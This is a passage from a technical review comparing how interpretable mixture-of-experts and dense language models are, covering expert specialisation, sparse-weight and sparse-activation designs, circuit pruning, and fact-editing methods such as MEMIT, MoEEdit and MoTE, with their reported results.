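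The concentration may partly result from how neurons are counted. OLMoE runs only one eighth of its feed-forward neurons on any one token and the rest can't contribute, so 1 percent of all its neurons equals 8 percent of those running. OLMo-7B runs all its neurons on every token. Using many different prompts weakens this effect, but would remove it only if the prompts used all the experts about equally.

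Wang, Li and colleagues then masked the most important parts and measured how often the right answer stayed among the model's top ten predictions.

| Masked parts | Drop in OLMoE | Drop in OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Most important attention head | 0.1% | 16.5% |
| Ten most important attention heads | 9.4% | 50.4% |
| Top 1% of feed-forward neurons | 35.5% | 96.2% |

They describe OLMoE's knowledge as distributed and robust. That robustness makes it harder to remove a fact, because the model kept about two thirds of its performance after the neurons that looked most important were masked. The dense model's near-total collapse doesn't make it easier to edit, because losing almost every answer at once suggests that the masked neurons support many facts, or the model's output in general. The experiment doesn't test whether anyone could remove one fact from either model and keep the others.

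Routing may not explain the large difference for attention heads, because both models have ordinary attention layers without experts. Routing could affect attention indirectly during training, but the models also differ in their number of layers and heads, active parameters and training text, and any of these could contribute.

### Models trained on the same text

Two smaller studies trained their own MoE and dense models on the same text, and neither found a simple advantage for experts. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained a five-layer dense model and a five-layer MoE model with equal active parameters on the same billion tokens. They then trained a crosscoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder that describes both models with one list of features but gives each feature a separate direction in each model. A feature with a much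 longer direction in one model belongs mainly to that model.

The crosscoder found 3,226 features specific to the dense model, 910 specific to the MoE model and 18,940 shared ones. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati conclude that the MoE model learns fewer but more specialised features. However, the MoE-specific features fired more often than the shared ones, while the dense-specific features fired less often. Features that fire on more tokens are usually less specific, so this result suggests that the MoE-specific features are less specialised. The counts are also uncertain, because many supposedly shared features had unrelated or even opposite directions in the two models, and nobody checked what the features meant.

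Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Wide Experts*, trained 19-layer models on the same 10 billion tokens, with nearly equal computation per token. They examined the output vector of the feed-forward layer. For 1,900 of its coordinates in each model, a language model wrote a description from 20 passages and rated how well it fitted 20 others. To correct for vague descriptions, they also rated each coordinate's passages against a description borrowed from another coordinate:

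$$\text{specificity} = \frac{r - q}{1 - q}$$

Here $r$ is the rating of the coordinate's own description and $q$ is the rating of the borrowed one. The MoE model had a higher $r$ than the dense model (0.630 against 0.573), but borrowed descriptions also fit its coordinates better ($q$ of 0.495 against 0.317). Its specificity was therefore lower, at 0.268 compared with 0.375. In both models, randomly chosen axes were at least as specific as the original coordinates.

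The neurons inside experts could still be cleaner. In dense models too, Arora and colleagues needed far more output coordinates than neurons to describe a circuit, and an MoE layer also adds up the outputs of several experts. If routing does make neurons cleaner, an investigator has to read the neurons themselves to benefit. The comparison used one trained model of each design, and the MoE model's layers were unusual, with 768 experts of eight neurons each.

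### Clean neurons in mixed experts

The probing results describe individual neurons rather than whole experts, so they can be consistent with *RouterInterp*'s evidence that an expert's topics are often unrelated. An OLMoE expert has 1,024 neurons. A polysemantic expert that handled 50 unrelated topics would still have about 20 neurons for each, so every neuron could respond to a single topic.

The router and the neurons inside each expert also use different information. Ye and colleagues predicted the top-ranked expert with 38 to 78 percent accuracy from only the 2 percent of the vector's entries with the largest activations. A single routing decision is therefore fairly coarse and can send a game manual and a LaTeX formula to the same expert. The expert's neurons also receive the information the router doesn't use, so they can still respond differently to the two.

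Routing may also make a neuron appear to have a single meaning when it does not. A neuron that would respond to both subscripts and French appears to respond only to subscripts if its expert never receives French. That apparent meaning could change if a developer retrained the router or forced other tokens into the expert.

A single expert also does not contain everything related to a topic. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* reports that the top 6.25 percent of neurons for a given domain were spread over the equivalent of 14 to 38 percent of a layer's experts, depending on the model, or about 9 to 24 experts in a layer of 64. Someone looking for a behaviour can expect to find its neurons in a minority of the experts, but would still have to search several and separate the relevant neurons from those that serve other topics.

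## Models trained to have readable parts

Developers chose routing to save computation, so any gain in readable neurons is a side effect. Several groups have trained for readability directly. Some start from a mixture-of-experts design and make its units smaller or less active, while *EMO* (2026) describes pretraining a mixture-of-experts model for modularity. Others start from a dense model and remove most of its connections, or let very few of its neurons fire. All of these models are small by current standards, so how fast the computation they need grows with size matters as much as how readable their parts are.

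### Experts built from halves

If a layer had as many experts as text has narrow topics, no expert would have to handle unrelated topics. Memory limits how many experts a layer can have. An earlier design called PEER gives each expert a single neuron, but a million experts that take vectors of 2,048 numbers as input still need 4.3 billion parameters in every layer.

Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Monet*, got around this by assembling experts from interchangeable halves. Each layer stores 512 first halves, which compute neurons from the input, and 512 second halves, which turn neurons into an output. Any first half $i$ can be combined with any second half $j$:

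$$E_{ij}(x) = V_j\,\sigma(U_i x + b_i) + c_j$$

Here $\sigma$ is the activation function, $U_i$ and $V_j$ are weight matrices, and $b_i$ and $c_j$ are constant vectors. The 1,024 halves give $512 \times 512 = 262{,}144$ experts and use 1/512 of the memory that separate experts would need. A second version of Monet splits each expert into left and right parts instead.

The router can't weight each expert independently, because it scores the two sets of halves separately and multiplies the results. If it gives first halves 3 and 9 the weights 0.7 and 0.3, and second halves 20 and 41 the weights 0.6 and 0.4, then expert (3, 20) gets 0.42, (3, 41) gets 0.28, (9, 20) gets 0.18 and (9, 41) gets 0.12. It can't select only (3, 20) and (9, 41). Each layer has several such routers, which loosens the restriction without removing it. Monet also computes all the first halves for every token and then multiplies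 most of them by zero, so it doesn't save computation the way a standard MoE model does.

Park and colleagues give examples of experts that respond to meaning rather than spelling. One responds to "Bay" in "Bay Area" and another to the same letters in "Bayesian". These examples were hand-picked, and removing experts gives better evidence. For each of 14 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, they deleted the experts whose routing probability was at least twice as high for that subject as for any other. On average, accuracy fell by 2.7 percentage points on the targeted subject and by 0.2 points on the others. The targeted drop was largest for chemistry, at 5.5 points, and only 0.8 points for law.

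Those drops look small partly because the model had little to lose. Monet models of this size score about 34 or 35 percent on the exam, where guessing gives 25. Deleting the chemistry experts may therefore have removed about half of the model's knowledge beyond guessing, while most of its knowledge of law survived. The effect was clearer for programming languages. After Park and colleagues deleted the Python experts from a model trained on code, the share of Python problems it solved at least once in 100 attempts fell by 30.6 points, while the average for five other languages fell by 1.1. Deleting the JavaScript experts lowered the JavaScript score by only 9.1 points.

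The comparison with ordinary models is less convincing because neither test removed an amount comparable to Monet's. No expert in OLMoE met the two-to-one rule, so the researchers deleted the expert that each subject activated most. In a dense Llama-style model, they switched off an average of 6 percent of the neurons per subject, compared with 2.2 percent of Monet's experts. Both models lost more performance outside the targeted subject than Monet did.

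Toxic language was harder to remove. The researchers ranked experts by how strongly their routing scores correlated with toxic text and deleted the top 4.1 percent. The model's probability of producing something toxic after a toxic prompt fell from 93 to 77 percent, with no change in its benchmark average. The largest deletion, 14.4 percent of the experts, reduced that probability to 56 percent and lowered the benchmark average by about one point.

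To measure how Monet's design affects performance, Park and colleagues trained dense models with about the same total number of parameters on the same 100 billion tokens. At the largest size, the dense model averaged 52.0 percent on eight benchmarks, and the two versions of Monet averaged 51.1 and 50.3 percent. For comparison, inserting sparse autoencoders into the feed-forward layers of Gemma 2 2B lowered its average from 57.1 to 47.3 percent before any features were removed.

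### Routing to the quietest experts

Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, kept the number of experts at eight and tried to make the neurons inside them cleaner. Their design, MoE-X, rests on a way of rewriting an MoE layer. Take the neuron vector $z_j$ of each expert, multiply it by the expert's routing weight $g_j$, and join the results end to end:

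$$z = [\,g_1 z_1,\; g_2 z_2,\; \dots,\; g_N z_N\,], \qquad y = W_{\text{down}}\, z$$

The matrix $W_{\text{down}}$ consists of the experts' output matrices placed side by side, and $y$ is the MoE layer's output. An MoE layer is therefore one very wide feed-forward layer in which most neurons are zero because their expert has a weight of zero. Yang and colleagues found in preliminary tests that wider layers and fewer active neurons tended to make neurons easier to interpret. Standard experts make the layer wide, but almost every neuron in a selected expert is active.

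MoE-X changes this in two ways. Its experts use ReLU, which cut the number of active neurons in the two running experts from about 4,091 to 166. Its router also favours whichever experts would have the fewest active neurons. Counting them directly would mean running every expert, so the router estimates the count. If the weights that feed an expert's $D$ neurons follow a bell curve, then so do the neurons' inputs, with some mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ that depend on the token. The number of positive inputs is then about

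$$D\,\Phi(\mu / s)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. In an expert with 2,048 neurons, a ratio of −1 predicts 325 active neurons and a ratio of 0 predicts 1,024, so the router would prefer the first expert. The estimates closely tracked the real counts.

Chess is a good test because the board position is known exactly. The researchers trained eight-layer models on written game records and checked whether single neurons detected facts about the board. Coverage is the average F1 score of the best neuron for each fact, and reconstruction measures how well the neurons recover the whole board. All models in the table use the same number of parameters per token.

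| Model | Validation loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense with ReLU | 0.215 | 0.312 | 0.581 |
| Monet, halves version | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Standard MoE | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

The special router contributed little. Reconstruction was already 0.829 with ReLU experts and an ordinary router, and it was 0.740 with the special router alone. Coverage hardly differed between MoE-X and a standard MoE model. The dense model had 4,096 neurons, while the eight experts had 16,384 in total (2,048 each). Part of the advantage over dense models may therefore come from choosing the best neuron from a larger set, as in the probing experiments of Herbst and colleagues.

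Monet did worse than the ordinary dense model on the chess test. Yang and colleagues suspect that the cause is its linked routing scores, which keep experts from acting independently, but they didn't test this. This result and Park and colleagues' can both be right, because Park and colleagues removed thousands of experts at once to affect performance on a subject, whereas the chess test measures whether individual units match individual facts.

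The small version of MoE-X had a perplexity of 19.4 on web text, slightly worse than the 18.4 of a standard MoE model, while the medium version did slightly better, with 14.8 against 15.4. A language model then described 1,000 neurons and predicted from each description which texts would activate the neuron. The descriptions of the small model's neurons worked about as well as those of sparse autoencoder features from GPT-2 Small. The medium model's worked better, but it is larger than GPT-2 Small. MoE-X doesn't need an autoencoder, and using one in GPT-2 Small raised perplexity from 22.8 to 31.6.

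### Experts with one neuron each

In the small models in *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, every expert is a single neuron that reads one direction of the input and writes one direction of the output. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) identified the words that each of these experts promotes by multiplying its output direction by the matrix that the model uses to score words. One expert in the last layer promotes "before", "after", "prior" and "earlier", and another, two layers below, promotes European capitals.

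The paper's inspection of all 8,192 experts found that 65 percent were moderately polysemantic, although the paper describes such single-neuron experts as monosemantic by construction. About 15 percent had ten top words that all belonged to one category. Another 8 percent seemed to turn one kind of input into another, such as verb stems into endings, and 12 percent handled very common tokens and formatting fragments. A single-neuron expert writes in one direction, but that direction can still promote several unrelated groups of words.

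The clear labels predicted what happened when the researchers intervened. Their router picks the experts whose positions are closest to the token's, so they steered the model by moving a token's position towards a chosen expert. Steering towards the expert for words about time raised the probability of such words by a median of 321 percent over 44 prompts, including recipes and chemical formulas where time was irrelevant. The median increase was 56 percent for place experts, and the increase was only about 20 percent for experts in military and legal words, which are closer to what a safety team might want to control.

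Blocking one expert for place names lowered the probability of such words by 23 percent, while blocking a random expert changed nothing. That control is weak because only 12 of a layer's 1,024 experts run on each token, so a random one would almost never have run anyway. Blocking the experts for numbers and for connectives such as "moreover" had almost no effect because the router rarely selected them on the test prompts. A correct label therefore doesn't show that an expert matters for a particular text. Replacing the output direction of the expert for places lowered the probability of place words by 46 percent on relevant prompts and had no effect on control prompts.

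None of this depends on the unusual router. Ternovtsii and Bilak repeated the steering in a model with an ordinary linear router and raised the probability of place words by 293 percent. They think the advantage of positions is that people can find experts without running text through the model. But the word lists come from the experts' output directions, which single-neuron experts have under any router. The linear version also predicted text slightly better. All the models had at most 84 million parameters, so the results may not apply to experts as large as those in Kimi K3, which have 3,072 neurons each.

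### Removing most of the connections

Making experts small limits how much each one can do, but every neuron inside them still receives the whole input vector. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes dense models trained so that nearly all their weights are zero and each neuron connects to only a few others.

After each training step, the program keeps the weights with the largest magnitudes in every matrix and sets the rest to zero. If it keeps two weights in a matrix containing 0.9, −0.05, 0.3 and −0.7, the result is 0.9, 0, 0 and −0.7. The optimiser still computes gradients for the zeroed weights, so a weight can return if a later update makes it large enough. The models start dense, and the permitted share of nonzero weights shrinks over the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Gao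 and colleagues also let only a quarter of the activations be nonzero at each point, a much looser limit than the one on weights.

They trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. To find the circuit for a task, they gave every part of the model, down to single neurons and attention channels, a number $\tau_i$ that decides whether the part stays. A part with a positive $\tau_i$ works normally, and any other part is frozen at its average activation. They then adjusted these numbers by gradient descent to minimise

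$$L_{\text{task}} + c \sum_i \mathbb{1}[\tau_i > 0]$$

The sum counts the parts that stay, and $c$ sets how much weight that count gets. The count changes only in jumps and has no useful gradient, so the method uses the slope of a smooth curve instead. The search ends with the smallest circuit that reaches a task loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right token a probability of about 86 percent.

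Circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in dense models with a similar training loss. Freezing the circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact ruined performance on the task. The circuits that Arora and colleagues found in ordinary dense models also have few neurons, but far more connections.

### How the model closes a quotation mark

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where one of these reads from or writes to the residual stream, and an edge is one nonzero weight.

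Two neurons in the first feed-forward layer prepare for the later steps. One marks where a string begins and is positive when the token is an opening bracket followed by either kind of quotation mark. The other records the type of quotation mark, with a positive value for double and a negative value for single.

An attention head in a later layer carries this information to the end of the string. The head sets its weights by matching a query from the current token against a key from each earlier one, and what it copies from each token is called a value:

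$$a_s = \frac{\exp(q\,k_s)}{\sum_{s'} \exp(q\,k_{s'})}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_s a_s v_s$$

In this circuit, the key comes from the neuron that marks the opening, the value comes from the neuron that records the type, and the query is nearly constant. Suppose $q\,k_s$ is 5 at the opening mark and 0 at nine other tokens. The opening mark then gets an attention weight of $e^5/(e^5 + 9)$, or about 0.94. If its value is +1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, and the other values are zero, the head outputs +0.94 or −0.94. A positive output raises the score of a closing double mark, and a negative output raises the score of a closing single mark.

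For a task this simple, the explanation is close to complete. Gao and colleagues also checked the parts on ordinary code and found that some, but not all, had the same meaning everywhere. The circuit uses nine of the 41 edges that the two neurons and the head's key and value channels have. The team is optimistic that someone could have found this circuit by following the connections, without knowing the task. That would be valuable in an audit, because auditors aren't given a task to start from.

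Their circuit for counting brackets is less encouraging in that respect, because its six main channels have 283 edges. But it led to a testable prediction. To tell a nested list from a flat one, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over all earlier tokens and compares the result with a threshold. If the threshold is 0.15, a nested list with two opening brackets in ten tokens is above it, at 0.2, and a flat list with one is below it, at 0.1. But if the nested list is 20 tokens long, its two opening brackets average only 0.1, so the model should treat it as flat. The unpruned model made this mistake on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability.

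### Whether pruning finds the model's own circuit

A small circuit that solves a task may differ from the one the full model uses. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the method on two-layer models trained on children's stories. The sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, and the difference was less consistent on the third. But pruning could also find circuits for things the model doesn't do. With about 30 nodes, a pruned model learned to output "is" after "when leo went to the woods" and "when" after the same sentence about a girl, which is nonsense. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", took about ten nodes.

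Drori also found that pruning can produce a circuit that follows the wrong rule. In "when rita was at the house, alex hugged", the next word should be "her", for the person named first. The examples used for pruning always paired a male name with a female one, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name. Of 100 runs with different random starts, 77 reached the target loss, and many of those produced circuits that used only this second rule. The full model can't have relied on that rule, because it was right 81 percent of the time when both names had the same gender.

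One cause is the normalisation step before the final scores. If ten nodes each slightly raise the right word's score and pruning leaves two, the residual stream becomes shorter. Normalisation then scales it back to full length, which amplifies the two remaining contributions. When Drori fixed the normalisation at its original values, the circuits became much larger, though not always more faithful.

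These results come from setting removed parts to zero. Gao and colleagues instead replaced them with their average values, which in Drori's models gave circuits of around 100 nodes even for pronouns. Drori blames the pruning and draws no conclusion against sparse training. The mistakes on long lists are therefore better evidence for the bracket circuit than its size is, because they appeared in an unpruned model.

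Comparisons between circuits are also fragile. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained models with about 416 million parameters to predict steps in simple logical proofs, with 0 to 90 percent of their weights set to zero. When they compared the ten most important attention heads in a dense model and a sparse one, the two seemed to share much of their circuitry, but many heads had tied scores and a fixed rule had decided which of them to count. When they broke ties at random, the overlap fell sharply. The connections overlapped little to begin with.

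### Explaining single weights

If a sparse model has few enough weights, one could try to explain each of them without choosing a task first. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, automated this. They set one weight to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short program describing those tokens. To test a description $f$, they restored the weight only on the tokens that fit it:

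$$\text{recovery}(f) = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_{\text{off}} - L_0}$$

$L_0$ is the normal loss, $L_{\text{off}}$ is the loss without the weight, and $L_f$ is the loss with the weight restored only where $f$ applies. If the loss is 2.3400 normally, 2.3404 without the weight and 2.3401 with the partial restoration, the recovery is 0.75, which just passes. Restoring the weight on all the other tokens must recover no more than 0.25. The description may also apply to at most half of the text, which excludes descriptions that fit nearly everything.

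One weight in Gao and colleagues' model passed almost perfectly. It matters when the token is "import" or "from", and restoring it on those tokens recovered the entire effect. The table shows how many of the nonzero weights passed on the text used to write the descriptions, and how many passed reliably across ten new samples.

| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
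| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The figures in the second column are more reliable than the abstract's higher range of 12 to 31 percent. The gap between sparse and dense models widens under the stricter test. About a quarter of the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models passed. Drori's two models share an architecture and training text, so this comparison is better controlled than most comparisons between MoE and dense models.

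Still, 85 percent of the nonzero weights in the best model have no reliable description. Some may have a clear role that the programs can't express, because the programs look at only a few neighbouring tokens and can't represent a condition like "inside an open string". They can express a condition like a company name that triggers insecure code, provided the sample text contains the name. The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, so an auditor who learned that a weight reacts to the name would still have to find out what it makes the model do.

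### What sparse weights cost

Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of the same ability. Part of the reason is that scattered nonzero weights, like scattered active neurons, don't suit hardware built for dense blocks. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second in the units that multiply such blocks, and about 60 trillion in the rest of the chip. For the same reason, the researchers think such models are unlikely ever to reach frontier capability. In a post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, the team calls having to pretrain a new model a drawback, but accepts it because the circuits come out so clean, without the interference weights that make dense models hard to map.

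Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed lowered its loss and made its circuits smaller. But Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and a November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still lists this as an open problem. Sheng and Fu's 90-percent-sparse model has about 42 million nonzero weights, but it is far less sparse than the models with clean circuits and handles only a narrow family of proofs.

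*Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that training a dense model normally and then deleting its small weights did not give simpler circuits in two image classifiers, though this would take less compute than training under a limit on weights. The paper's explanation is that training under such a limit organises the computation around it, while later pruning only removes weights from a computation that formed without it. Yan and colleagues instead factor a trained matrix into sparse parts, which creates new units and has produced smaller circuits.

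Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the two side by side, with bridges between them before every attention and feed-forward layer. Each bridge is a small map that translates one model's activations into the other's. The training penalises translation errors. It also runs hybrids that start in one model and finish in the other, and penalises any difference between their predictions and the dense model's.

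A researcher can then change a readable part of the sparse model and translate the change into the dense model. In a bridged four-layer pair, Gao and colleagues took the channel that records the type of quotation mark and gave it the value for a single mark, although the text contained a double one. After translation, the change made the dense model much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A second edit, to whether a line of code should end in a colon, worked less well. Both edits changed temporary activations rather than stored weights, and two examples don't show that the models compute everything else in the same way. For large models, the researchers suggest bridging only a narrow set of texts, such as those involving deception, to avoid having to imitate the whole model.

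They are also interested in combining the two approaches by making the weights inside experts sparse. Like Elhage and colleagues, they think routing could reduce superposition.

### Few active neurons in a very wide layer

Limiting how many neurons fire may take fewer resources than limiting weights as a way to get readable units. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) trained five-layer models on children's stories and let only the $K$ most active neurons in each feed-forward layer keep their values. In the main model, 8 of 8,192 neurons fire per layer. Yang and colleagues derived the same arrangement from MoE layers by replacing experts with single neurons and removing the router.

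The researchers had a language model describe 100 neurons and then tell texts that activated each neuron from texts that didn't. It was right 86.6 percent of the time, compared with 60.5 percent for neurons from a dense model with the same loss. Width alone doesn't explain the difference, since a dense model with 8,192 neurons per layer reached only 66.7 percent. The circuits were small. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to reproduce 95 percent of the probability that the full model gives to "eat". In 14 of 15 further examples, the researchers found an equally good circuit with at most 50 neurons, and the median was 12.

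Since the units in this model are known, researchers can also use it to test tools for finding units in ordinary models. Korznikov and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder on one layer and compared the output directions they found with those of the real neurons. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the transcoder averaged 0.71 and the autoencoder 0.47, so neither recovered the true units exactly, even with the right number of features. When the researchers trained an ordinary dense layer to imitate the sparse one, each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse layer's neurons, much as Elhage and colleagues had conjectured.

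From 35 models, Korznikov and colleagues fitted a formula for the loss:

$$L = 1.696\, M^{-0.038}\, K^{-0.015}$$

$M$ is the number of neurons per layer divided by the length of the input vector. Lowering $K$ from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3 percent, and making the layer 2.3 times as wide brings it back down. The paper takes this as a sign that large readable models might be practical.

Their own main model was less efficient than that, since a dense model matched its loss with only an eighth as many neurons. The sparse layer also computes all 8,192 neurons to find the top eight, so the extra width adds computation as well as memory. When the layers were widened to 16,384 neurons with eight active, 23 percent of the neurons almost never fired, so less of the added width was usable.

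## Intervention experiments: finding, rewriting and removing behaviours

Labels, probes and routing records can suggest which part of a model is responsible for a behaviour, and changing that part tests the suggestion. If the behaviour changes too, the part affects it, but other parts may also produce it, so editing one part may not remove the behaviour completely. For example, deleting Monet's chemistry experts probably left about half of its chemistry knowledge in place.

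### Rewriting a fact in a dense model

Suppose a developer wants a dense model to complete "The capital of France is" with "Lyon". Locate-then-edit methods do this by changing $W_{\text{down}}$, the output matrix of a feed-forward layer, usually near the middle of the model. They treat the layer as a memory in which the key is $h$, the vector of neuron activations at "France", and the value is the output $W_{\text{down}}h$, which later layers turn into an answer.

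The method first searches for an output vector that would make the model answer "Lyon". It then looks for a change $\Delta$ to the matrix that minimises

$$\lVert (W_{\text{down}} + \Delta)K_1 - V_1 \rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta K_0 \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert \Delta \rVert^2$$

The columns of $K_1$ are the keys of the facts to rewrite, $V_1$ holds their new values, and $K_0$ holds keys from other text. The three terms penalise getting the new facts wrong, changing the outputs for other text, and making a large change. Setting the gradient to zero gives the answer in one step, without further training:

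$$\Delta = (V_1 - W_{\text{down}}K_1)\,K_1^{T}\left(K_1K_1^{T} + K_0K_0^{T} + \lambda I\right)^{-1}$$

For example, a layer might have two neurons and one output. The fact to rewrite has the key (1, 1), a fact to preserve has the key (1, 0), and the edit must raise the output for the first fact by 1. If $\lambda$ is close to zero, the best change adds nothing to the first neuron's weight and 1 to the second's. But if the key to rewrite is (1, 0.1), almost the same as the one to preserve, the second weight has to rise by 10. The output for any other fact that uses the second neuron then changes ten times as much. Superposition makes such overlaps common, so an edit can be exact on the facts the developer listed and still damage others.

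In 2022, Meng and colleagues introduced ROME, which rewrites one fact in one layer. Their 2023 method, MEMIT, rewrites many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. They chose the layers by causal tracing. This technique adds noise to the vectors for the subject of a prompt, such as "France", which usually makes the model answer incorrectly. It then restores the original activations one layer and one token at a time. If restoring a layer brings the correct answer back, that layer helps to produce it.

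*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) found that in GPT-J, a dense model with 6 billion parameters, how strongly tracing linked a fact to a layer revealed almost nothing about whether editing that layer would work. The two were related in one variant of the editing task, but even there, knowing which layer was edited predicted success far better than the tracing result did. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a large enough change in one layer can outweigh what the others contribute. A successful edit is therefore evidence that a layer can control the answer, but it is little evidence of where the model stored the fact.

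### Rewriting a fact when the layer has a router

In an MoE layer, each expert that runs has its own output matrix, so an editor has to decide how to divide the change among them. Suppose two experts run with weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the layer's output has to rise by 1. Changing only the second expert would require raising its output by 3.7. The smallest total change, measured by the sum of squares, raises the first expert's output by 1.21 and the second's by 0.45. These amounts are proportional to the routing weights and don't depend on which expert held the fact.

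Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MoEEdit*, extended the dense objective to all the experts in a layer:

$$\sum_{i \in \text{edited}} \Big\lVert \sum_{n} g_{i,n}(W_n + \Delta_n)h_{i,n} - v_i \Big\rVert^2 + \sum_{i \in \text{preserved}} \Big\lVert \sum_{n} g_{i,n}\Delta_n h_{i,n} \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{n} \lVert \Delta_n \rVert^2$$

For text $i$, $g_{i,n}$ is the routing weight of expert $n$, $h_{i,n}$ is that expert's neuron vector, and $v_i$ is the desired output. $W_n$ is the expert's output matrix. Solving this in one step requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every neuron in the layer. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, with 128 experts of 768 neurons, that matrix would have 9.7 billion entries. MoEEdit adjusts one expert at a time while holding the others fixed, so each step inverts only a 768 by 768 matrix. It makes about ten passes over the experts, skipping those that didn't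 run on any of the facts in the batch.

An edit can also change which experts run in later layers. If it changes the input to a later router by $\delta$, that router's scores change by $R\delta$, and an expert just below the cut-off can replace one just above it, even on texts unrelated to the edited fact. To limit this, MoEEdit collects each expert's neuron vectors on texts where the model's behaviour should stay the same, and allows only changes that have almost no effect on those vectors. If the experts' outputs don't change, later routers receive the same input.

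To test the method, the researchers rewrote 1,000 facts in batches of 50, using CounterFact, a collection of false statements made for this purpose. The table shows how often the models preferred the new answer on the edited prompts and on paraphrases of them, and how often they still answered correctly on related prompts whose answers should not have changed.

| Model and method | Edited prompts | Paraphrases | Prompts that should not change |
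|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, before editing | 13.3% | 15.1% | 84.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 80.7% | 64.0% | 41.4% |
| UnKE, a method for dense models | 89.3% | 82.9% | 48.2% |
| MoEEdit | 99.3% | 94.1% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b, before editing | 11.8% | 14.7% | 84.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 83.4% | 58.4% | 55.7% |
| UnKE | 78.0% | 44.4% | 73.9% |
| MoEEdit | 95.9% | 44.1% | 81.1% |

MoEEdit's edits to gpt-oss-20b worked on almost every prompt they were made for but on fewer than half of the paraphrases. Someone who tested only the original wording would wrongly conclude that the old fact was gone.

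Routing changed much less with MoEEdit than with the other methods. The sets of experts that Qwen3-30B-A3B used before and after editing had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.88, so about 7.5 of the eight experts stayed the same. After fine-tuning, the similarity was about 0.27, so only three or four did. Without its restriction on the changes, MoEEdit reached 0.73. Routing also changed about as much on untouched facts as on edited ones, so ordinary editing methods disturb routing even for facts they don't target.

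Maksimov, Aletov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates*, found a way to avoid the large inversion. If $\Psi$ has one column for each edit and one row for each neuron in the layer, then

$$\Psi^{T}(\Psi\Psi^{T} + \lambda I)^{-1} = (\Psi^{T}\Psi + \lambda I)^{-1}\Psi^{T}$$

For a batch of 50 edits, the left side inverts a matrix with 98,304 rows, and the right side inverts one with 50. With this shortcut alone, edits to Qwen3-30B-A3B carried over to only 69.7 percent of paraphrases. Maksimov and colleagues then limited the change to patterns of variation that the experts in a layer share, which raised the figure to 82.6 percent. They call the resulting method MoTE.

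Applying 1,000 edits to that model took 77 seconds with MoTE and 477 seconds with MoEEdit, not counting the search for the new output vectors. On the larger Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the times were 113 and 717 seconds. MoTE's edits were slightly worse in most tests. In the same study, MoEEdit's success rate on a second set of facts was 75.3 percent, but its developers had reported 84.5 percent, so differences of a few points between these methods mean little.

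MoTE also shows that a successful edit can reveal little about where a model stores a fact. It builds the change from patterns common to the experts, so it generally alters every expert in the layer, including those that never ran on the edited fact. Neither study edited a dense model for comparison, so they don't show whether facts are easier to rewrite in mixture-of-experts models or in dense ones.

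Removing experts tests more directly where a fact is stored. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) cites evidence that experts in Qwen1.5-MoE specialise in pairs such as countries and their capitals. In *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), researchers excluded the experts that the router most often chose for such facts. They scored recall by averaging 1 divided by the rank of the right answer, so a right answer scores 1 in first place and 0.5 in second.

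Removing each model's top ten experts lowered the score for recalling capitals from 1.0 to 0.76 in OLMoE, from 1.0 to 0.93 in Mixtral, and from 0.71 to 0.40 in Qwen1.5-MoE. Removing only the top expert changed the score by at most 0.03. The chosen experts clearly affect the recall of capitals in OLMoE and Qwen1.5-MoE, but all three models kept more than half of their score without them. Removing ten experts affected Mixtral less than OLMoE, although ten is about 4 percent of Mixtral's 256 experts and only 1 percent of OLMoE's 1,024.

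### Removing knowledge

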